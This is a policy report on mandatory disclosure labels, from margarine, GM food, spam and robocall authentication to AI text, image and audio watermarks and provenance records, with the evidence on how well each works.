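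The colour of margarine was also controversial because the law held it to a different standard from butter. Swift used the same dye that dairies frequently used in butter. Ohio banned all colouring in margarine in 1894, according to a later opinion of the U.S. Supreme Court, but butter could still be dyed yellow. Rules on AI could create a similar double standard. If newspapers and film studios use AI throughout their work, a heavy labelling requirement that applies only to newcomers' products will seem intended more to protect established firms than to inform the public.

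New Hampshire had already repealed its pink rule by the time the court heard the case, but other restrictions lasted much longer. Congress abolished the federal margarine taxes in 1950, and in 1967 Wisconsin became the last state to lift its ban on yellow margarine. A disfiguring mark can evidently survive for decades when a strong industry supports it and the marked product has a substitute. Such a mark would be much harder to sustain against AI once most voters were using AI themselves.

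### Labels on genetically modified food

Opponents of labels on genetically modified (GM) food, including many scientific bodies, feared that a compulsory label would look like a safety warning. Researchers could test this in Vermont, the only American state to bring such a law into force, on 1 July 2016. A federal law replaced Vermont's law within weeks, but the labels stayed on packets for months. They read "produced using genetic engineering" or "partially produced using genetic engineering".

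Kolodinsky and Lusk (2018), in *Mandatory labels can improve attitudes toward genetically engineered food*, compared opinion in Vermont with opinion in the rest of the country, before and after the labels appeared. They had 7,871 survey responses. The method, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that opinion in the two places would have moved in parallel without the law. Any change in the gap between them is then the effect of the labels. These were the average scores on a scale from 1 to 5, where a higher number means more opposition or concern:

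| Survey | Vermont | Rest of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | 3.74 | 3.19 |
| March 2015 | 3.78 | 3.34 |
| March 2016 | 4.01 | 3.16 |
| November 2016 (after labels) | 3.47 | 3.36 |
| March 2017 (after labels) | 3.72 | 3.19 |

The average gap fell from 0.63 before the labels to 0.34 afterwards, a drop of about 0.28 points. Controlling for respondents' age, education, politics and other characteristics barely changed this. The published headline figure, a 19% fall in opposition, comes from a version of the model that also allows for separate trends in Vermont and the rest of the country. That version gives a drop of 0.59 points, about twice as large, but opposition in Vermont had been rising before the law, and the model in effect assumes it would have kept rising. The percentage is also on the high side, because Kolodinsky and Lusk divided the drop by the predicted score after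 labelling. Dividing it by the score their model implies without labels would give 16%.

The individual surveys are weaker evidence than the average suggests. Scores in March 2017 were almost the same as in March 2014, both in Vermont and elsewhere. Much of the effect therefore depends on an unusually high reading just before the law and an unusually low one a few months after it. The two groups also answered different questions. Vermonters said by telephone whether they supported or opposed GM ingredients, while people elsewhere said online how worried they were about GM food as a health hazard. This does not matter if the difference between the questions stayed constant, but nobody can check that it did. The study also measured opinions in only a single state and did not measure what people bought.

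The study shows fairly well that the labels caused no obvious alarm. Kolodinsky and Lusk suggest that a label may give people a sense of control. Lusk also told Wallheimer, a writer at Purdue University, that shoppers may have found it reassuring to see the label on brands they already trusted.

British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled GM tomato purée in 1996, and it sold well at first. By the end of 1999 the main chains had withdrawn it and were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand foods. EU law by then required labels on food containing GM soya or maize, and manufacturers could avoid the label by changing the recipe. Labels were not the only cause, since newspapers and campaigners were also attacking GM food and the mad cow disease scandal had damaged trust in official assurances. After the withdrawals, there were no longer sales from which to judge whether shoppers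 would have chosen the labelled products.

The two cases are compatible if the retailers' response matters as much as the shoppers'. GM maize and soya were in so much American processed food that removing them would have been expensive, so Vermonters saw the label on familiar products. European retailers could find alternatives and preferred to avoid controversy. An AI label could have either result. Stock photo agencies, publishers and advertisers can refuse labelled work while unlabelled work is plentiful, and if they do, creators will be tempted to hide their use of AI. When most work involves AI, refusing it becomes impractical, and the label may become as unremarkable as it seems to have been in Vermont. Attitudes to food may not carry over to pictures and text, but laboratory studies test AI labels directly.

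### Nutrition labels and the three disclosure fallacies

Campaigners for openness about AI often ask for "nutrition facts" for AI models. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that the comparison should worry campaigners. They identify three fallacies, each of which leaves a gap, in laws that make developers describe their training data. In the specification gap, the law requires information that doesn't serve its stated purpose. In the enforcement gap, nobody makes sure that companies disclose what they should or that the disclosures are true. In the impact gap, true information changes nothing, because people can't understand it, have no alternative to choose, or put no useful pressure on companies.

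Their main example of the enforcement gap is American food labels. They report that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in 1994 that 48% of sampled products had incorrect labels for vitamins A and C, and that it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

The FDA (1996) ran more than 2,000 laboratory tests on 300 food samples and found the label accurate in 91% of the tests, up from 87% in 1994. The lowest figure it reported by far was 54%, for vitamin A, partly because laboratories had trouble measuring it. The labels were reliable for most nutrients and poor for a few. Besides obtaining the two injunctions, the FDA made 21 seizures over labelling in that period and refused entry to an average of about 2,500 imported product lines a year, according to GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008), so the rule was again easiest to enforce at the port.

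The FDA's enforcement of food labeling rules did have gaps. Between 2001 and 2007 the number of American food firms under its authority grew from about 51,000 to more than 65,000, while the number inspected fell slightly, to 14,566. The FDA had no reliable count of the labels its inspectors reviewed, and most reviews could not have caught a wrong number. GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994) had warned that officials would test few foods in a laboratory and that looking at a label does not verify it. According to FoodIngredientsFirst's *CSPI FDA Misleads Congress on Agency Efforts to Halt Deceptive Food Labeling* (2006), a consumer group complained that the FDA had counted 28,000 label checks in a report to Congress on inaccurate labels, when inspectors had only looked to see whether the panel was there.

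Regulators of AI labels will also be tempted to count what is easy to count. They can quickly count the posts on a platform that carry an "AI-generated" label, but to check whether the right posts carry it, they need to know how each one was made. The FDA could check a biscuit's label by measuring its fat, whereas no laboratory can reliably tell from a paragraph's text whether AI wrote it.

Companies can also mislabel products out of caution. When American law began to require labels for sesame, an allergen, more foods listed it. Shen and colleagues explain that companies were less likely to be punished for declaring too much than too little. The headline of the Associated Press article they cite, "Sesame in more foods", indicates that more foods also contained it. Some bakeries found it easier to add sesame and declare it than to guarantee that none had got into the dough.

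AI labels create a similar incentive. The EU can fine a company for leaving off a required label, so a cautious company may put "may contain AI" on everything it publishes. As AI use spreads, this will look more reasonable and the label will become less useful. Readers can't use a label to judge whether the event in a news photograph happened if the same label covers photographs in which AI only brightened the sky.

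## Government evaluations of labels on junk email and phone calls

Senders of fraudulent email and recorded phone calls are much harder to find than the food companies the FDA regulates, and they lose money when a label helps people avoid their messages. The same is true of people who run deceptive bots. American states first required senders to label their own email, which achieved very little. Congress later required telephone carriers to vouch for the calls they put on the network, which has worked better, but still not well.

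Federal agencies have evaluated labels on both junk email and phone calls. They can compel companies to hand over data that outside researchers never see, but much of what they publish comes from companies with a stake in the findings.

### "ADV:" in the subject line

Twenty American states, starting with Colorado in 2000, passed laws requiring a label in the subject line of commercial email. The label was usually "ADV:", short for advertisement, though some states required one only on sexually explicit messages. The labels let people see at a glance that a message was advertising, or set their software to delete it.

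In a random sample of about 1,000 unsolicited commercial emails, FTC staff found that about 2% carried the "ADV:" tag, according to *False Claims in Spam* (2003). In 66%, they found something that looked false in the sender line, the subject line or the text. Roughly 450 of the emails came from the 11 million that the public had forwarded to the agency in the second half of 2002, another 450 from 250 undercover accounts whose addresses the FTC had posted around the internet, and 100 from FTC employees' own inboxes.

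The 2% is an imperfect measure of compliance because the laws covered only email to people in certain states. The FTC counted five states with labelling laws then in force. They had about 5% of the country's population, so full compliance might have produced a figure not far above 2%. But the count of five looks too low, because the FTC also describes a 2002 California case over missing labels. Adding California would raise the share of the population to about 17%. An email address doesn't reveal where its owner lives, so a careful sender would have had to label everything, and clearly very few did.

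Other evidence also suggests that many senders ignored labelling rules. In the FTC's *Subject Line Labeling As a Weapon Against Spam* (2005), the head of an email industry group recalled seeing "exponential growth in spam" but no labels under the state laws. Industry groups mostly opposed labelling, but a British parliamentary group also found in 2003 that most unsolicited email sent within the United Kingdom broke a similar rule, even when the sender was otherwise law-abiding.

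South Korea required the tag in 2001, but many senders wrote it in forms that filters would miss, such as "A\*D\*V\*". The legislature banned these variations, and later in 2002 it required an "@" symbol in the subject line. Korean officials acknowledged that spam had kept increasing before the "@" requirement. Any rule that lets senders write the mark themselves invites this sort of evasion.

FTC staff contacted the attorneys general of all 20 states and found one successful case. A California court imposed a $2 million penalty on a spammer who had broken nearly every provision of the state's law, including the one on labels. Missouri brought two cases but could not deliver the court papers to the defendants. These results are a poor test of what longer enforcement might have achieved, because 14 of the states passed their laws only in 2003 and Congress overrode all the labelling laws from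 1 January 2004.

### Why the FTC rejected a national label

The CAN-SPAM Act, which governs commercial email nationally, overrode the state laws. It required the FTC either to plan a federal subject-line label or to explain why it advised against one. The agency interviewed 30 people from 19 organisations and ordered nine internet providers, which together ran more than 60% of consumer email accounts, to describe their experience with spam. Of the 47 industry bodies that commented publicly, 40 opposed a label, while more than half of the 57 individuals who commented favoured one.

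The FTC advised against the "ADV:" label in June 2005. It expected legitimate marketers to comply and fraudulent ones to ignore the rule. If providers or customers then filtered out labelled messages, they would block honest advertisements but not fraudulent ones. People might also wonder whether an unlabelled message was safe.

The label would not help investigators either. Spam was easy to recognise and usually broke several laws already, so one more offence added almost nothing. Investigators struggled to find the sender, who could easily fake an address. The FTC therefore preferred email authentication, in which the receiving system checks that a message came from the domain shown in the sender's address, such as ftc.gov. It also noted that a subject line arrives with the body of the message, so the provider has already paid to receive the email by the time a filter can read the label.

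The vote was 4–1. Jon Leibowitz, who dissented, agreed that a label would barely affect fraud, according to the FTC. But he thought Congress mainly wanted to help people sort advertisements sent by legitimate companies, and that a label could be "a modest tool" for this. The majority replied that people already had better filters. The two sides largely agreed on the facts but judged the label against different aims.

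A label on AI-generated pictures can likewise help people sort ordinary pictures, even if no fraudster ever uses it. But if platforms show labelled pictures to fewer people, creators who comply will lose viewers to those who hide their use of AI.

By December 2005 the FTC had found that internet providers' filters could block the great majority of spam. It admitted that better filtering might explain the falling volume of spam more than the federal law did, as Mark (2005) reported in *FTC*. One compulsory label survived, a "SEXUALLY EXPLICIT" warning on pornographic email. The FTC filed its first complaint under that rule in January 2005, according to the Pew Research Center's *Canning Spam*.

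### From the caller's duty to the carrier's signature

Telephone law also began by requiring callers to identify themselves. Anyone who makes a robocall, an automated call with a recorded or artificial voice, must say who is calling at the start of the message and give a telephone number during or after it, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. This identity mark is easy to fake, because a fraudster posing as a bank can give the bank's name.

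Fraudsters can also "spoof" a call, which means making a false number appear on the recipient's screen. Like the CB operators who used nicknames, they hide behind an identity that nobody has checked. The telephone industry established a system for checking numbers in 2018, according to its governing body, STI-GA (2026). It has the ungainly name STIR/SHAKEN. In 2019 Congress passed a law requiring carriers to adopt it, and they have been installing it for about five years, according to Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) describes how it works:

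1. A carrier applies to the system's administrator for a token, which shows that it is an authorised carrier. It uses the token to get a digital certificate from one of 11 approved issuers. Certificates expire, so the carrier has to keep renewing them.
2. When a customer makes a call, the originating carrier decides how much it knows about that customer and the customer's right to use the number. It expresses this as a level of attestation: A, B or C.
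3. The carrier puts the calling number, its own identity and the level into a small data record and signs the record with a private cryptographic key. It attaches the record to the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the matching public key.
4. The record travels with the call through any carriers in between.
5. The receiving carrier fetches the public key and checks the signature. It can then use the level, together with other information, to decide whether to connect the call, block it or warn the customer.

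A valid signature proves which carrier vouched for the call and that nobody has altered the record since, but the carrier may still have been wrong to vouch for it.

The table defines each level and gives figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its data come from hundreds of carriers that use its products, so the figures may not represent the whole country.

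| Level | What the originating carrier asserts | Share of all calls received | Robocalls as a share of calls at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
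| C | It cannot vouch for the caller, for example because the call came from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

### Unsigned calls and false signatures

A call at level C was about five times as likely to be a robocall as one at level A. But level A calls were so much more common that, on these figures, they still made up about 39% of signed robocalls.

Only 54.8% of calls arrived with a signature in August 2026, the highest share TransNexus had recorded. (The three levels in the table add up to 47.5%, a difference that TransNexus does not explain.) Many calls arrive unsigned partly because they still pass through older telephone equipment, which can't carry signatures. Calls between the largest carriers carried a verified signature 84% of the time in early 2025, but calls from smaller carriers had a valid one only 21% of the time, according to TMCnet's *Robocalls Aren't Going Away* (2025).

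False signatures are a more serious problem, because they make a fraudulent call look safer than an unsigned one. The FCC collected several estimates in its May 2026 proposal:

- Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, reported that 48% of illegal calls had an A-level signature.
- The American Bankers Association examined 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half had an A or B.
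- Transaction Network Services, which sells call-analysis tools, looked at calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025. Certain large carriers had given an A to about 8% of theirs, and smaller carriers to 57%.

These figures measure different things and come from companies and trade groups that want particular rules or sell related services, but they all indicate that many carriers vouch for phone numbers they have not checked. The system's governing body reached the same conclusion in 2024.

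In the best-known example, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in January 2024 in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice suggested that they skip the primary election. The FCC found that a carrier called Lingo Telecom had put A-level signatures on 3,978 of these calls, all from a spoofed number. Lingo was supposed to base those signatures on its own knowledge, but it had relied on its customer's assurance that the customer had a verified link to the numbers.

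Carriers have a reason to be careless because, as Numeracle pointed out to the FCC, they earn money from the volume of calls, whether or not the calls are honest. But the offenders seem to be few. ZipDX, a telephone company that analyses robocalls, attributed 80% of the illegal calls it studied to 25 carriers. The FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, where carriers must describe how they prevent illegal calls, lists more than 10,800 providers. The United States has about 471 million telephone connections, so a regulator has a much better chance of watching the carriers than the callers.

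The FCC also has a penalty that it lacked on CB radio. The FCC (2026) explains that carriers may accept calls only from companies in the database, so removing a company shuts it out of American phone networks. The governing body can also take away a carrier's authority to sign. In 2025 it removed and added many providers after FCC orders, according to STI-GA. In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules, not yet adopted, that would make carriers investigate the companies that send them calls and refuse unsigned calls on modern networks. The rules would also write the three levels into the FCC's regulations.

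Signing calls has not brought the number of robocalls down. TMCnet put the total at 18.9 billion for the first four months of 2025, nearly 12% more than a year earlier. Such totals can include lawful calls, like appointment reminders, and there might have been even more illegal calls without signing. But so far, authentication has not helped telephone users as much as filters helped email users.

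### AI voices on the telephone

About three weeks after the fake Biden calls, on 8 February 2024, the FCC ruled that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, the 1991 law on automated calls. The ruling applied the law's existing restrictions to AI voices, so a telemarketer may use one with the recipient's prior written consent. As the legal news site JD Supra noted, the FCC (2024) exaggerated when it announced that it had made AI voices in robocalls illegal. The restrictions apply even if a live agent controls the voice to make it sound like a person speaking, according to Inside Global Tech's *FCC confirms TCPA artificial or prerecorded voice restrictions apply to AI technologies* (2024).

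Callers who use AI voices must therefore identify themselves, but this federal law does not require them to disclose that the voice is artificial. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (August 2024) proposed requiring callers to disclose an AI-generated voice clearly at the beginning of each call. Companies would also have to warn people, when asking them to accept automated calls, that some might use AI. The FCC asked whether the disclosure should include a special tone, an icon or some other signal, and which would be most effective. It also proposed exempting people with speech or hearing disabilities from the consent and identification rules when they use an artificial voice to make calls.

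The proposal would cover only outgoing calls, so a company could still use an AI voice to answer calls without saying so. More than two years later, there is no sign that the FCC has adopted or withdrawn the proposal.

Most recently, the Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, has asked the FCC to loosen its rules and let political callers use recorded or AI-generated voices on cellphones without prior consent. *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026) reported the group's argument that this would help campaigns reach more voters, in more languages. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that campaigns would use such calls deceptively. The petition was still pending on 20 October 2026, two weeks before the midterm elections, according to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026).

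A disclosure duty would have done little about the fake Biden calls, because someone impersonating a president would not disclose it. Accurate signatures might have helped more, because the calls would have arrived without an A rating. But a signature gives the receiving carrier information only about the number, so a campaign that uses a cloned voice and calls from its own number can properly receive an A.

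### Who could vouch for bots and synthetic media

Moving the duty from the sender to the carrier partly succeeded. It gave regulators a small group of companies they can find and expel, and it produced a label with some predictive value. The approach works badly where the carrier doesn't know its customer, profits from not asking who the customer is, or passes the call through equipment that drops the signature.

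For bots, social media platforms are the closest equivalent to carriers. They hold the account records, can see how often an account posts and whether it posts through their API, and can close it. A platform could grade accounts much as carriers grade calls, with the top level for holders whose identity it has verified and the bottom level for those it knows nothing about. A low grade would give readers some reason for caution even when nobody could prove that the account was a bot. A platform also has an advantage over a carrier because, when both users are on the same service, it acts as both the originating and the receiving carrier and doesn't need to trust another company's signature.

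Under this scheme, dissidents and many ordinary people who have good reasons not to give a platform their names would get the same lowest grade as bots. Platforms earn money from activity, much as carriers earn it from calls, so they too might give high grades carelessly unless a regulator checked a sample of those grades.

The companies that run AI generators are best placed to sign synthetic media, because they know it is artificial when it is created. Signed provenance records already use the same kind of cryptography as signed calls. The analogy is weaker here because the internet, unlike the telephone network, is open. The FCC can cut off a carrier that signs falsely or not at all, but anyone can circulate a picture from a downloaded model without permission. Platforms could refuse unsigned pictures, as the FCC wants carriers to refuse unsigned calls, but as long as most genuine photographs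 are also unsigned, this would turn away far more honest users than dishonest ones.

Telephone carriers are an obvious choice for marking AI voices because the signed record already travels with many calls. However, a carrier can use its own files to verify a customer's right to a number, but not to find out how the customer produced a voice. It would have to ask the customer, as Lingo did, or analyse the sound of the call, which would raise privacy objections even if the analysis were accurate.

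## Technical tests of AI watermarks and provenance records

A provenance record accompanies a file without changing its content, much as a telephone carrier's signature accompanies a call without changing the sound. A watermark alters the content itself, for example by slightly shifting word choices or pixel values. The EU and California both mandate marking only to the extent technically feasible, so how well these marks perform in tests affects what the law can require.

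### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then uses a random number to choose the next one. Often several tokens would work equally well, and a watermark leaves a pattern in the choices among them.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described an early method that is easy to follow:

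1. The software uses the previous token to start a random number generator, following a rule that the company can keep secret.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half. Each different preceding token gives a different split.
3. The software raises the scores of all the favoured tokens, and the model then chooses as usual.

In one test, the boost multiplied the weight of each favoured token by about 7.4. If two tokens were equally likely and only one was favoured, the model would choose that one about 88% of the time. After "Barack", however, "Obama" is so much more likely than anything else that the boost has little effect. A stricter version, which banned unfavoured tokens, could prevent the model from writing "Obama" there.

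The detector doesn't need the model. It recreates each split and counts the favoured words. A person who writes without knowing the splits should land in the favoured half about as often as a tossed coin lands heads. If G of the n words are favoured, the test is:

z = (G − n/2) / √(n/4)

The numerator is the number of favoured words above the expected half, and the denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how much that number typically varies by chance.

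Suppose that 130 of 200 words are favoured. Chance would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 7.07, so z is about 4.24. By the normal approximation, a human text would score this high about 11 times in a million. At that rate, a company that scanned 100 million human texts of this length would falsely flag about 1,100 of them. In a 20-word text, 13 favoured words are the same 65% share, but z is only 1.34, and chance produces a score that high about 9% of the time. A short product review or social media post may therefore provide too little evidence to judge.

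Kirchenbauer and colleagues flagged text as watermarked when its z-score exceeded 4. They detected 98.4% of roughly 500 watermarked passages, each 200 tokens long. Most of the passages they missed were predictable, often because the model was reproducing memorised text. In theory, this threshold gives about 3 false alarms per 100,000 human texts, but that rate assumes that words are statistically independent. A human text that keeps repeating one phrase breaks this assumption, so the detector should count each repeated phrase only once.

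### Later text watermarks

The 2023 method is now mainly of historical interest. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which replaces the favoured half with a knockout tournament. In the paper's simplest example, the software draws eight candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for each candidate. The candidate with the higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random, and the winner after three rounds becomes the next token. The paper's experiments generally used 30 rounds. A detector with the key checks whether the tokens in a text score higher than they would by chance.

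Google tested a text watermark on live users of its Gemini chatbot by comparing about 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance. This is strong evidence that users don't notice the watermark. The test did not measure how often Google could still detect the watermark after people edited the responses.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a version of SynthID-Text in August 2026 to comply with the EU's rules. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares the watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves still look random, but someone who knows pi can work out afterwards where they came from. Todd Carpenter, who heads the American standards body NISO, doubted in the academic publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen that favouring some words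 over others could leave quality unchanged. This objection applies more to the 2023 method, which makes favoured words more likely overall. SynthID-Text's tournament also pushes the model towards particular words at each point, but these pushes cancel out on average.

No text watermark works well where the model has little choice of words. Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark is sparse in factual statements and computer code, and that if Claude only corrects the grammar of a human's essay, the essay may contain too little of the watermark to detect. The problem may grow because more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, according to Dathathri and colleagues.

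Light editing can leave a text watermark easy to detect. Under the strict 2023 version, an editor who changed 200 of 1,000 words without knowing the splits would leave about 800 favoured words, for a z of about 19. Thorough rewriting does more damage. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) concluded that text watermarks may not be robust enough for many uses, and focused on images, sound and video instead.

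### Checking a text watermark from outside

An inspector who generates text with a provider's model knows the text is artificial, but normally needs the provider's detector to check it for a watermark.

In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for signs of a watermark in model output, mainly that of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. A watermark that depends on the preceding words should bias the next choice in the same direction each time those words recur. Desyatirikov therefore had the model write a number and then name one of four fruits, thousands of times, to see whether particular numbers went with particular fruits.

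The first ten versions of the test found nothing. A redesigned version with forty-digit numbers found a large shift in Fable and much smaller ones in two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and it refused some numbers more often than others. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the official result was inconclusive. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift as large as Fable's. Anthropic later marked the two Claude models, and one of them then showed a similar shift. This makes the watermark the most likely explanation but does not prove it.

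According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations can apply to use the company's detector, but the general public can't yet use it.

Each company also has its own key, so a teacher with an essay of unknown origin would need to try every company's detector. Each added detector raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, and their errors were independent, a human-written essay would have about an 18% chance of being flagged by at least one.

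### Image watermarks

An image watermark is a faint pattern spread across the picture. One neural network adds it, and another learns to recognise it in pictures that the developers have cropped, compressed or recoloured.

*SynthID-Image* (2025), Google's account of its own watermarking system, reports one of the most thorough tests. The developers marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 ordinary edits, such as rotation, compression, filters and added text. They set the detector to wrongly flag an average of 0.1% of unmarked images under the harshest edits. It found 99.98% of the marked images when the strength of the edits varied at random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its harshest. Seven rival models found between about 66% and 91% in the random test. Most of them did worst on edits that reshaped the picture, such as rotating or flipping it.

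Google chose these edits and had trained its system to withstand such changes, so the result may overstate how well the system works. It still shows that a watermark can survive the edits most people make to pictures on their phones.

A false alarm rate of 0.1% can still matter when marked images are rare. If a platform received a million images and 10,000 carried the mark, the detector would find nearly all of those but also flag about 990 unmarked images, so about one flag in eleven would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms, but the detector would then miss more marked images.

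Google can update its detector at any time, but it can't change the watermarks in pictures already in circulation, so the detector has to keep recognising every earlier version of the watermark.

Independent tests are rarer and messier. OpenAI has also adopted SynthID for its images, and Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, ran 400 pictures through OpenAI's public checker. The checker flagged none of the 200 real photographs, though with a sample of that size the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.8%. It flagged 36 of the other 200, which were AI-generated pictures that people had posted on X in late April 2026.

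OpenAI was only starting to add the watermark, so the 18% is not a detection rate. The checker found no watermarks in pictures posted before 25 April, but found them in 36 of the 55 posted from that day on. Some of the other 19 may have been made before then. X had removed the provenance records from all 200 pictures, so the 36 watermarks were the only marks left to find.

### Audio watermarks

An audio watermark is a signal added to a recording that is too faint to hear. Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger (2026), in *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, tested an established watermark, AudioSeal, and their own design, DeltaMark, on 2,000 three-second clips of speech. They focused mainly on neural codecs, which compress a recording into a short code from which a neural network rebuilds the sound. The table gives the percentage of marked clips each detector found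 and the percentage of unmarked clips it wrongly flagged.

| Treatment | AudioSeal: found | AudioSeal: false alarms | DeltaMark: found | DeltaMark: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.6 |
| Added white noise | 52.0 | 0 | 99.7 | 15.1 |
| One neural codec, once | 100 | 0.5 | 99.9 | 2.2 |
| The same codec, four times | 11.2 | 0 | 89.3 | 2.8 |
| A second codec, three settings | 55.2–91.0 | 0 | 96.5–99.5 | 0.3–0.4 |
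| A third codec | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 0.2 |

Neither design is clearly better. DeltaMark survived more treatments but raised more false alarms, and its recordings scored worse for sound quality. *CRAW* (Chernin and Fetaya, 2026) describes neural codecs and noise removal as routine in storage and transmission. If so, honest users will sometimes destroy a mark without knowing it was there.

Compression can also raise the false alarm rate. In *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026), AudioSeal's detector wrongly flagged 46% to 75% of unmarked clips after eight passes through one neural codec, while most other detectors tested stayed at or below 2.5%. A detector that flags most unmarked clips would probably flag most marked ones too, so a high detection rate in that case is weak evidence that the watermark survived.

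Reading a watermark's message is harder than detecting the watermark. In a test by Brulec and colleagues, AudioSeal's detector found every marked clip after a single pass through a neural codec, but it recovered the complete message from only 65% of them. The message was 16 bits long, enough for two letters of text, and the details California requires in a hidden disclosure take far more space. A practical solution is to put a short reference number in the watermark and keep the details in a separate record.

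### What a provenance record proves

The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a camera, editing program or AI generator writes a series of statements about how a file was made and changed. The tool ties these statements to the content, bundles them into a "claim" and signs the claim with a cryptographic key.

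Anyone with suitable software can then check the signature to see whether the statements or the protected parts of the file have changed since signing, and whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. C2PA (2025) describes a second list, for the services that certify the time of signing. A valid result shows who vouches for the file's history, but a signed photograph can still mislead, for example if somebody staged the scene.

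The record is easy to lose. It disappears if a platform removes it on upload, someone takes a screenshot or a program saves the file without it. The copy then looks like any file that never had a record. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Durable Content Credentials* proposes keeping a second copy of the record in an online database. Software could find that copy using a watermark or a fingerprint (a code calculated from the content).

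Young and colleagues examined how well combinations of records, watermarks and fingerprints withstand attack. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only 20 of the 60 combinations they modelled gave high confidence. All 20 relied on either a valid record or a watermark that led to one. A fingerprint alone was not enough, because different pictures can produce the same fingerprint.

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, are more critical. Their security analysis found faults in the standard and in the approved software that checks signatures:

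- Nikon revoked a camera's certificate in November 2025 after a photographer used the camera to sign an AI image. Months later, one checking tool still called the signature valid and another called it invalid. Neither reported the revocation.
- The signature does not have to cover the whole file. On one Google phone, it left out the location.
- An image from the Arizona Secretary of State's trial of the system passed the check in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

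C2PA certifies products largely on the basis of their makers' own reports. Golaszewski and colleagues still call provenance signals a useful partial step, but they advise against relying on them for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence until C2PA fixes these problems.

### Why a missing mark proves so little

A detected mark is good evidence that AI had a part in the content, as long as false alarms are rare. But while some generators don't mark their output, the absence of a mark doesn't prove that content was made without AI. *VendorBench-100* (2026) adds that an enormous amount of unmarked content is already in circulation.

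Suppose that half the pictures on a website come from AI, that 60% of those carry a readable mark and that false alarms are negligible. A picture with a mark is almost certainly AI-generated, but one without a mark has a 29% chance of being AI-generated too. The chance is higher for a picture that someone is using to deceive, because deceivers have good reason to choose a generator that adds no mark. People can also remove or forge every kind of mark described here.

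Even a genuine watermark doesn't show who composed the text. If someone writes an essay in Polish and Claude translates it into English, the translation carries the watermark because Claude chose all the English words. The detector can't distinguish the translation from an essay that Claude wrote from scratch.

For unmarked pictures, the main alternative is software that guesses from a picture's appearance whether AI made it. Ali tested four such programs on the same 400 images. The best found 84% of the AI images and flagged no real ones, while another wrongly flagged 19% of the real ones. Ali then added SynthID as a fifth method and required at least two of the five to agree. This found 91.5% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 2% of the real ones. That is useful to an investigator, but a newspaper checking thousands of genuine photographs this way would wrongly flag dozens of them.

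### The case against mandates

Lisinska and Castro (2024), in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, argue that governments should not require marks. People who intend harm will remove the marks or use generators that don't add them. Companies use different systems, so no single tool can check everything. A mark also doesn't show whether content is true, and readers may distrust an accurate report merely because AI wrote it. Lisinska and Castro would rather target fraud and malicious deepfakes, and encourage voluntary provenance records on all content, whether or not AI made it. They reason that safe content does little harm if it loses its label, but people may believe harmful content that has lost one.

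Carpenter adds that a yes-or-no mark doesn't show how someone used AI. Carpenter wrote the blog post, but used dictation software, automatic spelling correction and Claude for fact-checking. Carpenter also worries about surveillance and cites Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor whom investigators traced with the help of invisible dots on a printed document. Anthropic says its watermark contains no information about the user. Carpenter accepts that there is no sign of such tracking but sees no technical obstacle to it.

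Young and colleagues share some of these doubts, although Microsoft helped to found C2PA. They write that the near-permanent marks California asks for are not technically feasible. The act requires them only as far as is feasible, so a provider whose marks sometimes fail is not automatically breaking it, but the wording may lead the public to expect too much.

The critics are right about hostile users, but most people who make AI pictures are not hostile and won't bother to remove a mark. A watermark could help a platform label their pictures, a stock library sort its collection or an AI developer keep machine-made material out of its training data, even if a determined forger could defeat it. Young and colleagues similarly consider visible marks valuable for establishing habits of disclosure among people who mean no harm.

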